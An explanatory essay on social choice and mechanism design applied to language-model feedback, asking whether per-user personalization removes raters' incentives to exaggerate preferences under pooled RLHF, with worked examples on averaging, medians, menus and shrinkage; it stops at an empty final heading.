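# Whether personalization removes incentives to misreport preferences to a shared AI model

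## Why people might misreport to a shared model, and what personalization changes

A shared model is a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that millions of people use with the same weights, which are the numbers set by training. Those people differ in whether they want blunt answers or caveats, and equations or analogies. Developers collect evidence of these preferences and train the model on it. Since everybody gets the same weights, each person whose opinion enters the training may have a reason to overstate it. Someone who wants slightly shorter answers might ask for very short ones, expecting other people's opinions to pull the result back toward the middle.

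A common reply is that personalization removes the reason to misreport, because users who can each adjust their own copy of the model don't need to exaggerate to outweigh other users. Assessing this reply requires a few definitions. A report is anything a user does that the system treats as evidence of what they want, such as a rating, an instruction, a survey answer or a click. A misreport is a report that differs from the user's true preference and is chosen to get a better result. An exaggeration is a misreport that points in the same direction as the true preference but goes further. A rule for turning reports into a result is strategyproof if no user can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

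### How ratings become behaviour

Developers usually get people's opinions into a model's weights through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. First, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, though in some versions they rank or score several responses. Engineers then fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a response and returns a number, to predict those picks as well as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that earn high numbers. Everyone's picks go into one reward model, so they are pooled data, meaning reports from many people that a developer combines to train or set something common to all.

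Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method of fitting a reward model treats disagreement among raters as noise, as though they were all measuring one true quality and some had measured badly. If the raters in fact want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to holding a vote. In an idealized case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any number to any response, the fitted rewards rank the responses exactly by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that voters can manipulate by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last, regardless of where they would honestly place it.

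Conitzer and colleagues give a simpler case. Three people rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two say 6. If the developer averages the ratings, honest reports give (3 + 6 + 6)/3 = 5. The first rater can bring the result closer to 3 by reporting 0, which lowers the average to (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4. If the developer uses the median instead, exaggerating doesn't help, because the middle rating is 6 whether the first rater reports 3 or 0.

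The first rater's menu is the set of outcomes they can reach by varying their own report while the others' reports stay fixed. If the other two raters both report 6, averaging gives a menu from 4 (by reporting 0) to about 7.3 (by reporting 10). A first rater who wants a 3 gets 5 by reporting honestly, but could get closer by reporting 0. The median's menu contains only 6, so misreporting can't change the outcome. If the other two had reported 2 and 6, the median's menu would run from 2 to 6, and an honest report of 3 would give exactly 3.

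Averaging gets worse once everyone misreports. Suppose the other two, who want a 6, see the 4 and respond by reporting 9 each. The average goes back up to 6. The first rater is already at 0 and can't go lower, and the others have what they want, so nobody gains by changing their report. The first rater gets a 6, when honest reports from everyone would have produced a 5. The developer gets a data set of 0, 9 and 9, none of which matches anyone's real preference.

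Even when a lie helps the rater who tells it, its effect shrinks as the pool grows. In a pool of three, changing one report from 3 to 0 lowers the average by a full point. In a pool of a million, it lowers the average by three millionths of a point, probably too little for anyone to bother. But if a tenth of the million do it together, the average falls by 0.3. Raters also need to know something about the rule and about each other before they can exploit it. Conitzer and colleagues grant that ignorance may weaken the incentive, but warn that a developer often cannot count on it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined.

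### What strategyproof feedback costs

The median works in the rating example because the outcome is a single number and each rater wants that number as close as possible to their own. Few questions about how a chatbot should behave meet those conditions. For the others, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits what a voting rule can achieve. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in independent work published in 1975, considered voting rules that don't use chance and that let voters rank the outcomes in any order. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: one fixed voter decides everything, the rule can never produce more than two different outcomes, or some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting.

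A language model chooses among an enormous number of possible responses, so limiting it to two outcomes is impractical, and letting one person decide for everyone is undesirable. That leaves rules that someone can sometimes manipulate by misreporting their preferences. Adding randomness helps little, because a strategyproof rule must then be a lottery among rules that each depend on a single voter or choose only between two fixed outcomes.

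Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what this means for training on feedback. In their model a number of labelers, k of them, compare pairs of responses. Each labeler values certain known features of a response, cares about what the finished model does, and may answer as if they had different values. (A paid rater who never uses the model presumably has less at stake than this.)

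Their smallest example has two labelers and two responses. Suppose their two abstract features are brevity and warmth, and the first labeler cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 1/2 on both features, and response B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The labelers' total satisfaction is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so a method that maximizes the total picks A.

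If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like brevity, they appear to value A at zero and B at 3/4. Their margin in favour of B then looks like 3/4 instead of the true 1/4. The reported margin outweighs the second labeler's margin of 1/2 in favour of A, so the method switches to B. The first labeler's real satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second's drops from 1/2 to zero, and the real total falls from 1 to 3/4.

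Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can make the output of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to have a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Preventing misreporting can also make the model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof method does k times worse in the worst case than the best possible model, measured by the labelers' average satisfaction. With ten labelers, that is a tenth of the satisfaction they could have had. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method has to behave either like a dictatorship or like a choice between two fixed responses. A dictatorship does badly when everyone else dislikes what the dictator likes, and a choice between two fixed responses does badly when both are nearly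 worthless to everybody. Collecting more data does not help in either case.

These are worst cases, and the same researchers offer a partial way around them. They estimate each labeler's values separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the model that does best on a cautious estimate of those medians. A labeler can then gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) from lying, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, and κ measures how well those comparisons cover the things the model might do. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. A developer can therefore reduce the incentive to lie but not remove it, which may be enough in practice.

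The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the features vary independently, so that a developer could make the model warmer without also making it wordier. It also requires a list of the features, and it is hard to see how anyone would get a complete one for everything people want from a chatbot.

### Splitting the group

If every way of holding the vote is either open to manipulation or has serious drawbacks, not holding it looks attractive. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group that disagrees badly about where to go for dinner. Instead of taking a minority to a place it really dislikes, the group can split up, and everyone can go to their favourite restaurant. Similarly, there could be several AI systems. Each country might build one from its own citizens' feedback, or a developer might collect the feedback first and then form the groups.

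They present personalization as a remedy for disagreement and discuss strategic voting separately, without connecting the two. But personalization also removes a reason to misreport. If each rater has their own model, the rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 gets a 3, the two who want a 6 get a 6, and nobody can gain by exaggerating because there is no average to shift. In the terms of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, each rater is a dictator, which is one of the ways of being strategyproof that the theorem leaves open, and a dictatorship over only one's own model is hard to object to. This assumes that each model does what its user reports wanting and that nobody minds what other people's models do, conditions that need a more exact statement. It also assumes that every individual has a separate model, since even two people sharing one would still have to agree on what it should do.

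Conitzer and colleagues have reservations about creating multiple AI systems. Doing so may divide people needlessly, and sometimes it isn't feasible. For example, the US federal government may want a single system that affects every citizen, and they write that adopting two would amount to splitting the country. AI systems may also have to interact, which could lead to conflict if their goals differ. They think it might be best to avoid having multiple AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely.

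These worries also matter for honest reporting. Someone who cares what other people's systems do has an external preference, and they can't satisfy it by choosing well for themselves.

More recent arguments for personalization are based mostly on how well a model fits each user's preferences, with little about incentives. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines a group of raters in which 60 percent like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats. A model trained on all their ratings will favor direct answers and serve the 40 percent badly. A model that adapts to each person can serve them better without making the majority worse off. This is a good argument, but it assumes that people report their preferences truthfully and leaves open whether they would do so with a personalized model.

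### What users can adjust now

Users of the big assistants of December 2026 still share the same weights, unlike the diners, who split their group. What differs between users is a personal layer, meaning whatever makes the model behave differently for one user. Users steer their own instance when they change its behaviour through that layer.

The simplest form of personalization is written instructions. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions, in which users tell ChatGPT some background about themselves and the kind of answers they like. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* describes preferences that apply across an account and separate instructions for individual projects. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests entries such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes."

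Ready-made settings are coarser. OpenAI offers a default ChatGPT personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and the use of headers and lists to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Someone who wants only slightly more warmth has to choose between Default and More, though neither is quite what they want. Claude has comparable "styles". These settings all concern manner, and OpenAI notes that changing the personality doesn't change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules.

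Memory requires the least effort from the user and collects the most information. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory expanded. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save details during a conversation, mostly when the user gave it a strong cue. From April 2025 it also drew on past chats, and since June 2026 a more capable system has written and updated a summary of each user in the background, which the user can read and correct. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* explains that Anthropic gave all Claude users a persistent memory in March 2026, also in the form of a running summary. Google lets Gemini users opt in to a version that draws on past chats and connected Google apps.

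When memory is on, a passing remark becomes a report of the user's preferences, and the user may never learn which remarks the model used. Some of these reports may also affect more than the user's own personalization. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on.

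User-specific parameters, the deepest form of personalization, are still mostly confined to research. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer could in principle keep one set per user. Training each set separately takes a lot of computing and makes real-time updates impractical, so newer methods generate a user's parameters directly from their profile or assemble them from pieces learned on other users. A model personalized this way can therefore reflect a good deal of what the system learned from other people. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) focuses on what users share and what a system must still adapt for each of them separately.

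How deeply users can personalize a model affects whether they still have a reason to misreport their preferences. Gârbacea observes that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but can't easily reshape its underlying patterns of reasoning. A user who only wants fewer emojis can get that from a menu, but one who thinks the model reasons badly about medicine probably can't fix that with a menu setting, and so still has a motive to influence the shared weights.

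### OpenAI's plan of 2023

Letting users steer the model was an early idea. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* appeared on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, in response to complaints about political bias and offensive output. At the time, reviewers rated sample outputs under OpenAI's written guidelines, and the model generalized from their ratings. The company set out three plans.

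OpenAI planned to improve the model's default behaviour so that more people would find it useful without adjusting it. It would also let users define their AI's values within bounds, and would seek public input on both the defaults and the bounds. OpenAI wanted the model to be "customizable by each user up to limits defined by society". It wanted limits because customization without them could enable malicious uses and could produce sycophantic systems that merely amplify what people already believe. It wanted public input to avoid an undue concentration of power, including its own. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) followed in May 2023 with a programme of ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, and a public-input study came in 2025.

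Much of the promised customization has since arrived, at least for tone and format. But OpenAI never proposed customization alone. Users can choose their own level of warmth, but they still share a default, which applies to anyone who hasn't chosen, and bounds, which wouldn't limit anyone if every user could move them. OpenAI wanted people to decide many of these matters collectively, which requires gathering reports and combining them. A rater who thinks a response deserves a 3 can set a personal dial to 3. But when the question is where everyone's dial should start, or how far it should turn, that rater's report is again combined with the two sixes, and the incentive to misreport returns.

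## The argument that personal control makes honesty the best policy

There is a strong case that users have no reason to misreport their preferences about things they decide alone, without a shared default or common bounds. This argument has four premises.

1. (Separate outcomes) Each user's report affects how that user's own instance behaves, and nobody else's.
2. (Faithful choice) From whatever is available, the system gives each user the item that ranks highest according to that user's report.
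3. (Fixed menu) What is available to a user does not depend on what that user reports.
4. (Own outcome only) Each user cares how their own instance behaves and is indifferent to how other people's instances behave.

Suppose a user who likes blunt answers considers asking for even blunter ones. The menu is fixed, so exaggerating adds no new options, and the choice is faithful, so an honest report already gets the user the best item available. Exaggerating can therefore only get them the same item or a worse one. It has no effect on other people's instances, and the user wouldn't care if it did. The same reasoning applies to every other misreport, whatever anybody else reports, so the arrangement is strategyproof.

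The incentive to misreport is then exactly zero, however many users the system has. Pooling gives a weaker guarantee, because one rater in a pool of a million can barely move an average but still has a small incentive to misreport. Economists have a separate standard for such cases, called strategy-proofness in the large. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains that this standard requires only that truthfulness be approximately optimal in the limit of many participants.

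### The menu theorem

The argument is a special case of a general result about menus. A user's menu is the set of outcomes they can reach by changing only their own report. A rule is strategyproof exactly when every user always receives the outcome on their menu that ranks highest in their report.

Let r_i be user i's report, r_−i everyone else's reports, and f_i what user i receives. User i's menu is M_i(r_−i) = {f_i(r, r_−i) : r is any possible report}. The rule is strategyproof if and only if, for every r_i and r_−i, nothing in M_i(r_−i) ranks above f_i(r_i, r_−i) according to r_i. The short proof here follows Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*.

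Under a strategyproof rule, a user who reports honestly gets the item they like best on their menu. If they got item x when the menu also contained an item y that they liked better, some other report would have gotten them y, since y is on the menu. They would then gain by misreporting, which a strategyproof rule prevents.

For the other direction, suppose a rule always gives users the item on their menu that their report ranks highest. Only other people's reports can change a user's menu, so a user who misreports still gets something from the same menu. An honest report gets them the best item on that menu by their true preferences, so no misreport can do better and the rule is strategyproof.

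The fixed-menu premise can fail even though a user's menu, by definition, cannot depend on their own report. The system may pick from a smaller set that does depend on it. Suppose a system offers tones from 0 to 5 to people who describe themselves as serious, and tones from 5 to 10 to people who describe themselves as playful. A serious person who wants a 7 can get it by claiming to be playful, so their menu runs from 0 to 10. If they are honest, the best they can get is a 5, even though the system chooses faithfully from the set it offers them.

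Gonczarowski and colleagues note that this cannot happen if a system uses only other people's reports to determine the available set, then gives the user the item they ranked highest in that set. In that case, the set must be the user's menu.

The theorem also shows that strategyproofness does not require separate outcomes. Other people's reports may affect a user's menu, as long as the user's own report doesn't. In a serial dictatorship, which Gonczarowski and colleagues use as their opening illustration, applicants take turns in a fixed order and each gets their favourite among the places still free. People late in the order may have poor menus, but they still do best by naming their real favourite.

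Full separation also prevents groups from gaining by coordinating their reports, because each member already has the best item on their own menu and the other members cannot improve that menu. It weakens the motive to misreport that comes from external preferences, since users who dislike what other people's models do cannot change those models by misreporting their own tastes.

### Taxes and option sets

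Economists call this result the taxation principle. Peter Hammond published a version in 1979 in *Straightforward Individual Incentive Compatibility in Large Economies*. Hammond (1998), in *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies*, credits Roger Guesnerie with taking some ideas from the 1979 paper further in 1981.

In income taxation, for example, a government cannot observe how productive each person could be. It might ask everyone and then assign each person an amount of work and an income based on the answer. If nobody can gain by lying, the government could get the same result by publishing a tax schedule as a menu from which people choose how much to earn. Guesnerie (1995), in *Positive economics*, summarizes a result of this kind, which is that under certain conditions, an authority that cannot see people's private characteristics can achieve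 the same outcomes as a system of linear and nonlinear taxes.

Hammond worked with an idealized economy with a continuum of people, in which one person's report doesn't affect the overall distribution of reports. In 1998, he restated the result in terms of budget sets. A mechanism is strategyproof if and only if it gives each person their best option from a budget set that doesn't depend on their own characteristics. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* points out that with finitely many people, each person's menu of options can depend on the others' messages.

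Researchers who study voting also use the idea that makes the case for personal control so short, and they call it option sets. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows how little a strategyproof vote can achieve, and Barberà and Peleg (1990), in *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*, used option sets to prove a version of it in which voters' preferences have to be continuous. Weymark (2004), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Tops-Only Property*, traces option sets to several papers from the early 1980s, but credits Barberà and Peleg with much of the revival of interest in strategyproof voting.

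### One tone or three

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe use a chatbot whose tone can range from 0 (very blunt) to 10 (very warm). Ana wants a 2, Ben a 4 and Chloe a 9, and each wants the tone to be as close as possible to their own number. At first the developer sets one common tone by averaging the numbers they report.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone wanted | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Common tone if all are honest | 5 | 5 | 5 |
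| Reports if all are strategic | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Common tone if all are strategic | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Separate tones, honest reports | 2 | 4 | 9 |

If all three are honest, the tone is (2 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5. Ana can lower it to about 4.3 by reporting 0. Her menu runs from about 4.3 to 7.7, and she doesn't get the best item on it by reporting honestly, so by the menu theorem averaging is not strategyproof.

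Once all three are strategic, Ana reports 0 and Chloe reports 10. Ben can then get the 4 he wants by reporting 2, since (0 + 2 + 10)/3 = 4. Ana can't go lower, Chloe can't go higher and Ben has no reason to change his report, so the reports stay where they are.

Chloe is worse off than under honest reporting, but the total distance between the common tone and what the three users want falls from 8 to 7. As in the rating example, the reports still mislead the developer, who would think that Ben wanted a 2. Ben also had to guess what the others would report. If Ana and Chloe had been honest, he would have needed to report 1 to get the 4 he wanted.

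Now the developer gives each user a separate tone. Ana can choose any tone from 0 to 10, and if she reports 2, she gets a 2. If she reports 0 out of habit, she gets a 0, which is two points blunter than she wants. Exaggerating now gets a user a tone she likes less, and nobody has to guess what anyone else will report.

Even when each user gets a separate tone, the way a system collects reports can give users a reason to misreport. Suppose it offers only 0, 5 and 10, asks users for their ideal tone and gives them the nearest option. A user whose ideal is 7 but who prefers 10 to 5 would get a 5 by reporting 7 and a 10 by reporting 8. The system doesn't choose faithfully here because it can't tell from a single number how the user ranks the available options. Letting users pick from the list themselves, as ChatGPT's warmth setting does, avoids the problem. Coarse settings may frustrate users,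 but they don't by themselves give anyone a reason to misreport.

### Why the voting theorem does not apply

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a single outcome that everyone shares. If Ana and Chloe both had full menus for a common tone, the rule would have to set it to 2 for Ana and 9 for Chloe at once, so at most one of them can have a full menu. With separate tones, all three users can have full menus.

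The theorem also assumes that voters can rank the possible outcomes in any order, which isn't true here. If tones are whole numbers, an outcome for the three users is a list of three numbers, and there are 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 such lists. Ana looks only at her own number, so she is indifferent among the 121 lists that give her a 2, while an unrestricted voter could prefer some of them to others. Weymark makes a related point about his own results, which assume that everyone has the same set of possible preferences. That assumption suits public alternatives, but not private goods when people care only about their own consumption.

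*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) defines "freedom" as a person's influence over the outcomes that matter to them, and "power over others" as their influence over the outcomes that matter to other people. In an ordinary dictatorship, the dictator can choose any outcome and no one else can change it. Personal control instead gives every user complete freedom and no power over the others.

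Basteck and Lojkine also prove that if any outcome could be somebody's favourite, one strategyproof rule Pareto-dominates another exactly when it gives everyone more freedom, in the form of a larger menu to choose from. One rule Pareto-dominates another if it never leaves anyone worse off and sometimes leaves someone better off. If a chatbot can produce any tone for any user, no rule can satisfy users' reported tastes better than letting each of them choose from the full range.

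This argument requires that each user have a separate outcome and that one user's outcome not limit another's. People who trade goods may each care only about their own bundle, but the bundles have to add up to a fixed total. *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange* (Córdoba and Hammond, 1998) describes a result by Barberà and Jackson that, in such economies, a strategyproof trading rule that meets several other reasonable conditions lets people trade only in proportions fixed in advance, which generally wastes some of the possible gains. Tone is different, because giving Ana a 2 doesn't prevent Chloe from getting a 9. Computing time might be more like traded goods. If a developer had a fixed amount to divide among users who wanted longer reasoning, those users could have a reason to overstate their needs.

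### Who makes the argument

Researchers who argue for personalized over aggregated preferences mostly leave out the incentive argument. In a June 2026 position paper, Gârbacea bases the case for personalization on how well models fit their users and answers six objections, including the cost of computing and the instability of people's preferences. None of these objections concerns users who misreport. The paper discusses manipulation only by systems that exploit what they know about their users.

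Some of Gârbacea's proposals would nevertheless help satisfy the four premises. Developers would personalize behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as style and tone, and keep behaviour that could harm others the same for everyone. That would bring users closer to caring only about their own outcome. Users could also override what the system had inferred about them, which would make its choices more faithful. The incentive argument is at most implicit in these proposals.

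*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) makes a statistical argument for individualized models. It examines methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It finds that when there are several types of user, no such method can both approach the right policy as data accumulate and use those data efficiently. Achieving both requires individualized reward models, which take a lot of computing power to train and a lot of space to store. It also suggests that a single policy for all users may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

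One of their examples shows how personalization affects both fit and incentives. Three equally common types of reader want summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the other lengths at 0. With one reader of each type, giving everyone the same length produces a total value of 4 if the summary is long or short and 3 if it is medium. Giving each reader their preferred length produces 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

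Shirali and colleagues use the example to show that a common training method favours the medium summary. But a reader in the example could also gain by lying. If a developer picks the length with the highest reported total, long and short are tied, and the reader who likes long summaries can break the tie by claiming to value them at 5. With a personal model, the same claim changes nothing, because that reader would get long summaries anyway.

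*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating the incentive argument. It presents two frameworks for handling varied preferences. One learns different reward models for different people, and the other combines people's preferences into a single model. The paper identifies strategic misreporting as a problem for the aggregated model, comparing it to online rating systems in which users give extreme scores to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

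Park and colleagues' remedy also belongs to that framework. Labelers assign each possible answer a probability to show how much they like it, and the system combines these opinions. Each labeler also bears a cost, designed so that no labeler can gain by misreporting.

Park and colleagues' personalized models don't fully separate users' outcomes, so they may still need protection against misreporting. Park and colleagues don't argue otherwise, though it is a natural inference. One person's feedback is usually too little to train a good reward model, so they use everybody's feedback to learn a common representation, a set of features for describing responses, and then give each user their own weights on those features. A user's report can therefore affect other people's models through the common representation. In another version, they sort users into clusters that each share a reward model,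 so people in the same cluster still share an outcome.

For users who join later, Park and colleagues keep the representation frozen and learn only each newcomer's weights, so a newcomer's reports cannot alter the available features. Personalized training can thus satisfy a premise of the argument for some users but not for others.

### What honest reporting does not guarantee

Strategyproofness alone is a modest achievement. A chatbot that ignored everyone's reports and always used a tone of 5 would be strategyproof, since every menu would contain only one item. Personal control is attractive because it combines honest reporting with large menus.

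Large menus may still be bad for the people who choose from them. The argument takes users' preferences as given, and a user may honestly prefer flattery to criticism. Gârbacea warns that systems which satisfy current preferences too well could lock people into those preferences or gradually shift them in commercially useful directions. A system that changed what its users wanted and then gave it to them could satisfy all four premises at every step.

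Honest reporting also does not protect other people. A user who wants persuasive misinformation has every reason to say so if the system will supply it. Developers can prevent some of this harm by restricting the menu of options. The theorem holds for menus of any size, so removing harmful options for everyone gives no one a reason to misreport, as long as users cannot change the restrictions through their own reports.

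People may also misreport their preferences even when honesty is in their interest. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that participants in strategyproof mechanisms often choose strategies that cannot help them and may hurt them, possibly because they don't see that the mechanism is strategyproof. They propose describing a mechanism as a choice from a menu that the participant's own report cannot affect. A tone dial is easy to understand this way, but a memory that a chatbot assembles from years of conversation is much harder, because users may not know which remarks count as reports.

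Existing and proposed forms of personalization depart from the premises in different ways. When a system has little data on a user and pulls its estimate of their taste toward the average (shrinkage, in statistics), its choice is no longer faithful to that user's report. Systems that infer tastes from clicks can fail in the same way, and people who notice may start clicking to influence what the system infers. If feedback on a personal instance also trains the shared model, outcomes are no longer separate. A default set from pooled data is also a shared outcome for everyone who keeps it. Users who want to limit other people's instances care about more than their own outcome. If the bounds depend on who a user claims to be, the menu is not fixed.

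## Personal models built partly from other people's data

A developer with only a few reports from a new user usually infers the rest of that user's preferences from other people's reports. Because the resulting instance is only partly personal, its user can gain by exaggerating, even though nobody else uses it.

### Why personal models borrow

PRISM, a public data set in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries judged chatbots' answers, illustrates how little data one person supplies. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) dropped the participants with fewer than six conversations, and the 1,287 who remained averaged six each. Six conversations provide little evidence of what someone wants from a chatbot on every subject they might bring up.

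Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, consider it impractical to gather enough data from every user, or to store even a small set of added weights for each. They also point out that a chatbot has far too many possible responses for a developer to learn what one user likes by trying them on that user. The developer therefore has to use earlier users' records to work out how to learn quickly about a new one.

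### Features from everyone, weights from one user

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the usual design in its plainest form. A neural network turns each prompt x and response y into a short list of numbers φ(x, y), called reward features. Each user h has a list of personal weights v_h of the same length. The user's reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching weight:

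r_h(x, y) = v_h · φ(x, y)

The larger the difference in reward between two responses, the more likely the user is to pick the better one. Suppose responses have two features, brevity and warmth. Response A scores 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on warmth, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user with weights of 2 for brevity and 1 for warmth values A at 1.8 and B at 1.5, so leans toward A. A user with the opposite weights values A at 1.2 and B at 2.1.

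In practice, the features have no names. The developer learns them from many raters' comparisons, each labelled with the rater who made it, and fits the raters' weights at the same time. For a new user, the developer fits only the weights, as Park and colleagues do. This takes a simple statistical method and little data.

The features depend on having many raters, and more data from each rater can't make up for having few. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap between a model's accuracy in training and its accuracy on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, part of that bound remains however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater.

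Designs differ in how they limit the personal weights. *LoRe* (2025) requires them to be non-negative and add up to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of shared rewards. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) penalizes large weights, which pulls them toward zero. A user whose weights are all zero is treated as indifferent.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) write each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation, and penalize the size of the deviation. This penalty is a form of shrinkage. If a user has supplied little evidence, it keeps the deviation near zero, so the user's weights stay close to the population's.

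### How much data a user has to supply

Experiments with simulated users suggest that a few dozen comparisons are enough to adapt a model to a new user. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, and did not give the model a list of these properties. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the model predicted that rater's choices correctly about 70 percent of the time. It adapted well after thirty, and further comparisons helped only slightly.

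Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested eight personalization methods. For new simulated users, the best method needed between 30 and 300 comparisons to come close to a model trained on 100,000 comparisons from the user alone. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports gains from even fewer comparisons. Its accuracy on the Chatbot Arena-Personalized benchmark was 60 percent with one comparison per user, 65 percent with two and 73 percent with three, and a fourth did not improve it.

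Eldagla and colleagues used real people's choices and got much less encouraging results. They fitted their model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a larger data set from five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each. They then set every personal deviation to zero, so that everyone got the population's taste. On Community Alignment, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

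Removing the penalty, in case it was too strong, did not change this result, and neither did looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For people new to the model, personal weights fitted to five comparisons predicted about one percentage point worse than the population's taste, and weights fitted to up to 50 comparisons never predicted better than it.

Eldagla and colleagues also found that a formatting error had inflated LoRe's published accuracy. The released code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. Fixing the error lowered accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

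When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, their method found it, and test accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. But real people may still have individual tastes that are weaker than the planted one or take a form the method misses, and the study covered only one underlying reward model and two data sets. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reported useful results with human users from 5 to 20 comparisons each. Its task was to find a good item in a fixed pool of 20 responses or 40 images, which is probably easier than predicting what the same person will like on an unrelated subject.

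The planted preference also suggests why users might exaggerate. A user who always picked the shorter of two answers, even when the longer one was slightly better, would put a similarly clear signal into their data. A personal model may learn almost nothing from an honest user's mixed, moderate tastes but still pick up an exaggerated version of them.

### How shrinkage rewards exaggeration

A model with a single number shows why a developer would shrink a user's estimate toward the average and why the user would respond by exaggerating. All the figures are made up. Real systems don't follow this formula exactly and shrink whole lists of weights, but they also shrink toward the average.

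Suppose users want tones that vary around a population mean m with variance τ². The developer has n data points from one user, each equal to the user's true taste t plus independent noise with variance s². Call the average of these data points r. The instance delivers a tone of wr + (1 − w)m, where w is the weight on the user's own data. Its error is w(r − t) + (1 − w)(m − t), so the expected squared error, averaged over users, is

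w²s²/n + (1 − w)²τ².

The first term comes from the noise in the user's data, and the second from ignoring how this user differs from the rest. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight, w = n/(n + s²/τ²). If the noise in one data point has five times the variance of people's tastes, w = n/(n + 5). With five data points, the user's own data and the population mean get equal weight.

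Now take a user who wants a tone of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 when the population mean is 5. With w = 0.5, honest reports yield on average 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. To get exactly t, the user would have to report

(t − (1 − w)m)/w = (8 − 2.5)/0.5 = 11,

which is off the scale. Reporting 10 yields 7.5, which is still a full point better than honesty. The user's menu runs from 2.5 to 7.5 and an honest report doesn't get the best item on it, so by the menu theorem the rule is not strategyproof.

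| Data points from the user | Weight w on the user's data | Tone if honest | Ideal report | Tone from the best possible report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 5.5 | 23 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 7 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 8.33 | 8 |

If this user reports honestly, the result falls short of what they want by (1 − w)(t − m), which is 1.5 points after five data points and 0.3 after 45. The incentive to misreport never quite disappears, but it shrinks as personal data accumulate, and after a few hundred data points hardly anyone would notice it. A user who wants a 5 has no such incentive, because the mean is also 5.

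A newcomer with unusual tastes has the same incentive to exaggerate however many other users the chatbot has. A million other users give the developer a more precise estimate of the mean, but they don't change w. In a pooled vote, by contrast, one person's influence and gain from lying both shrink as the pool grows.

### Where the noise arises

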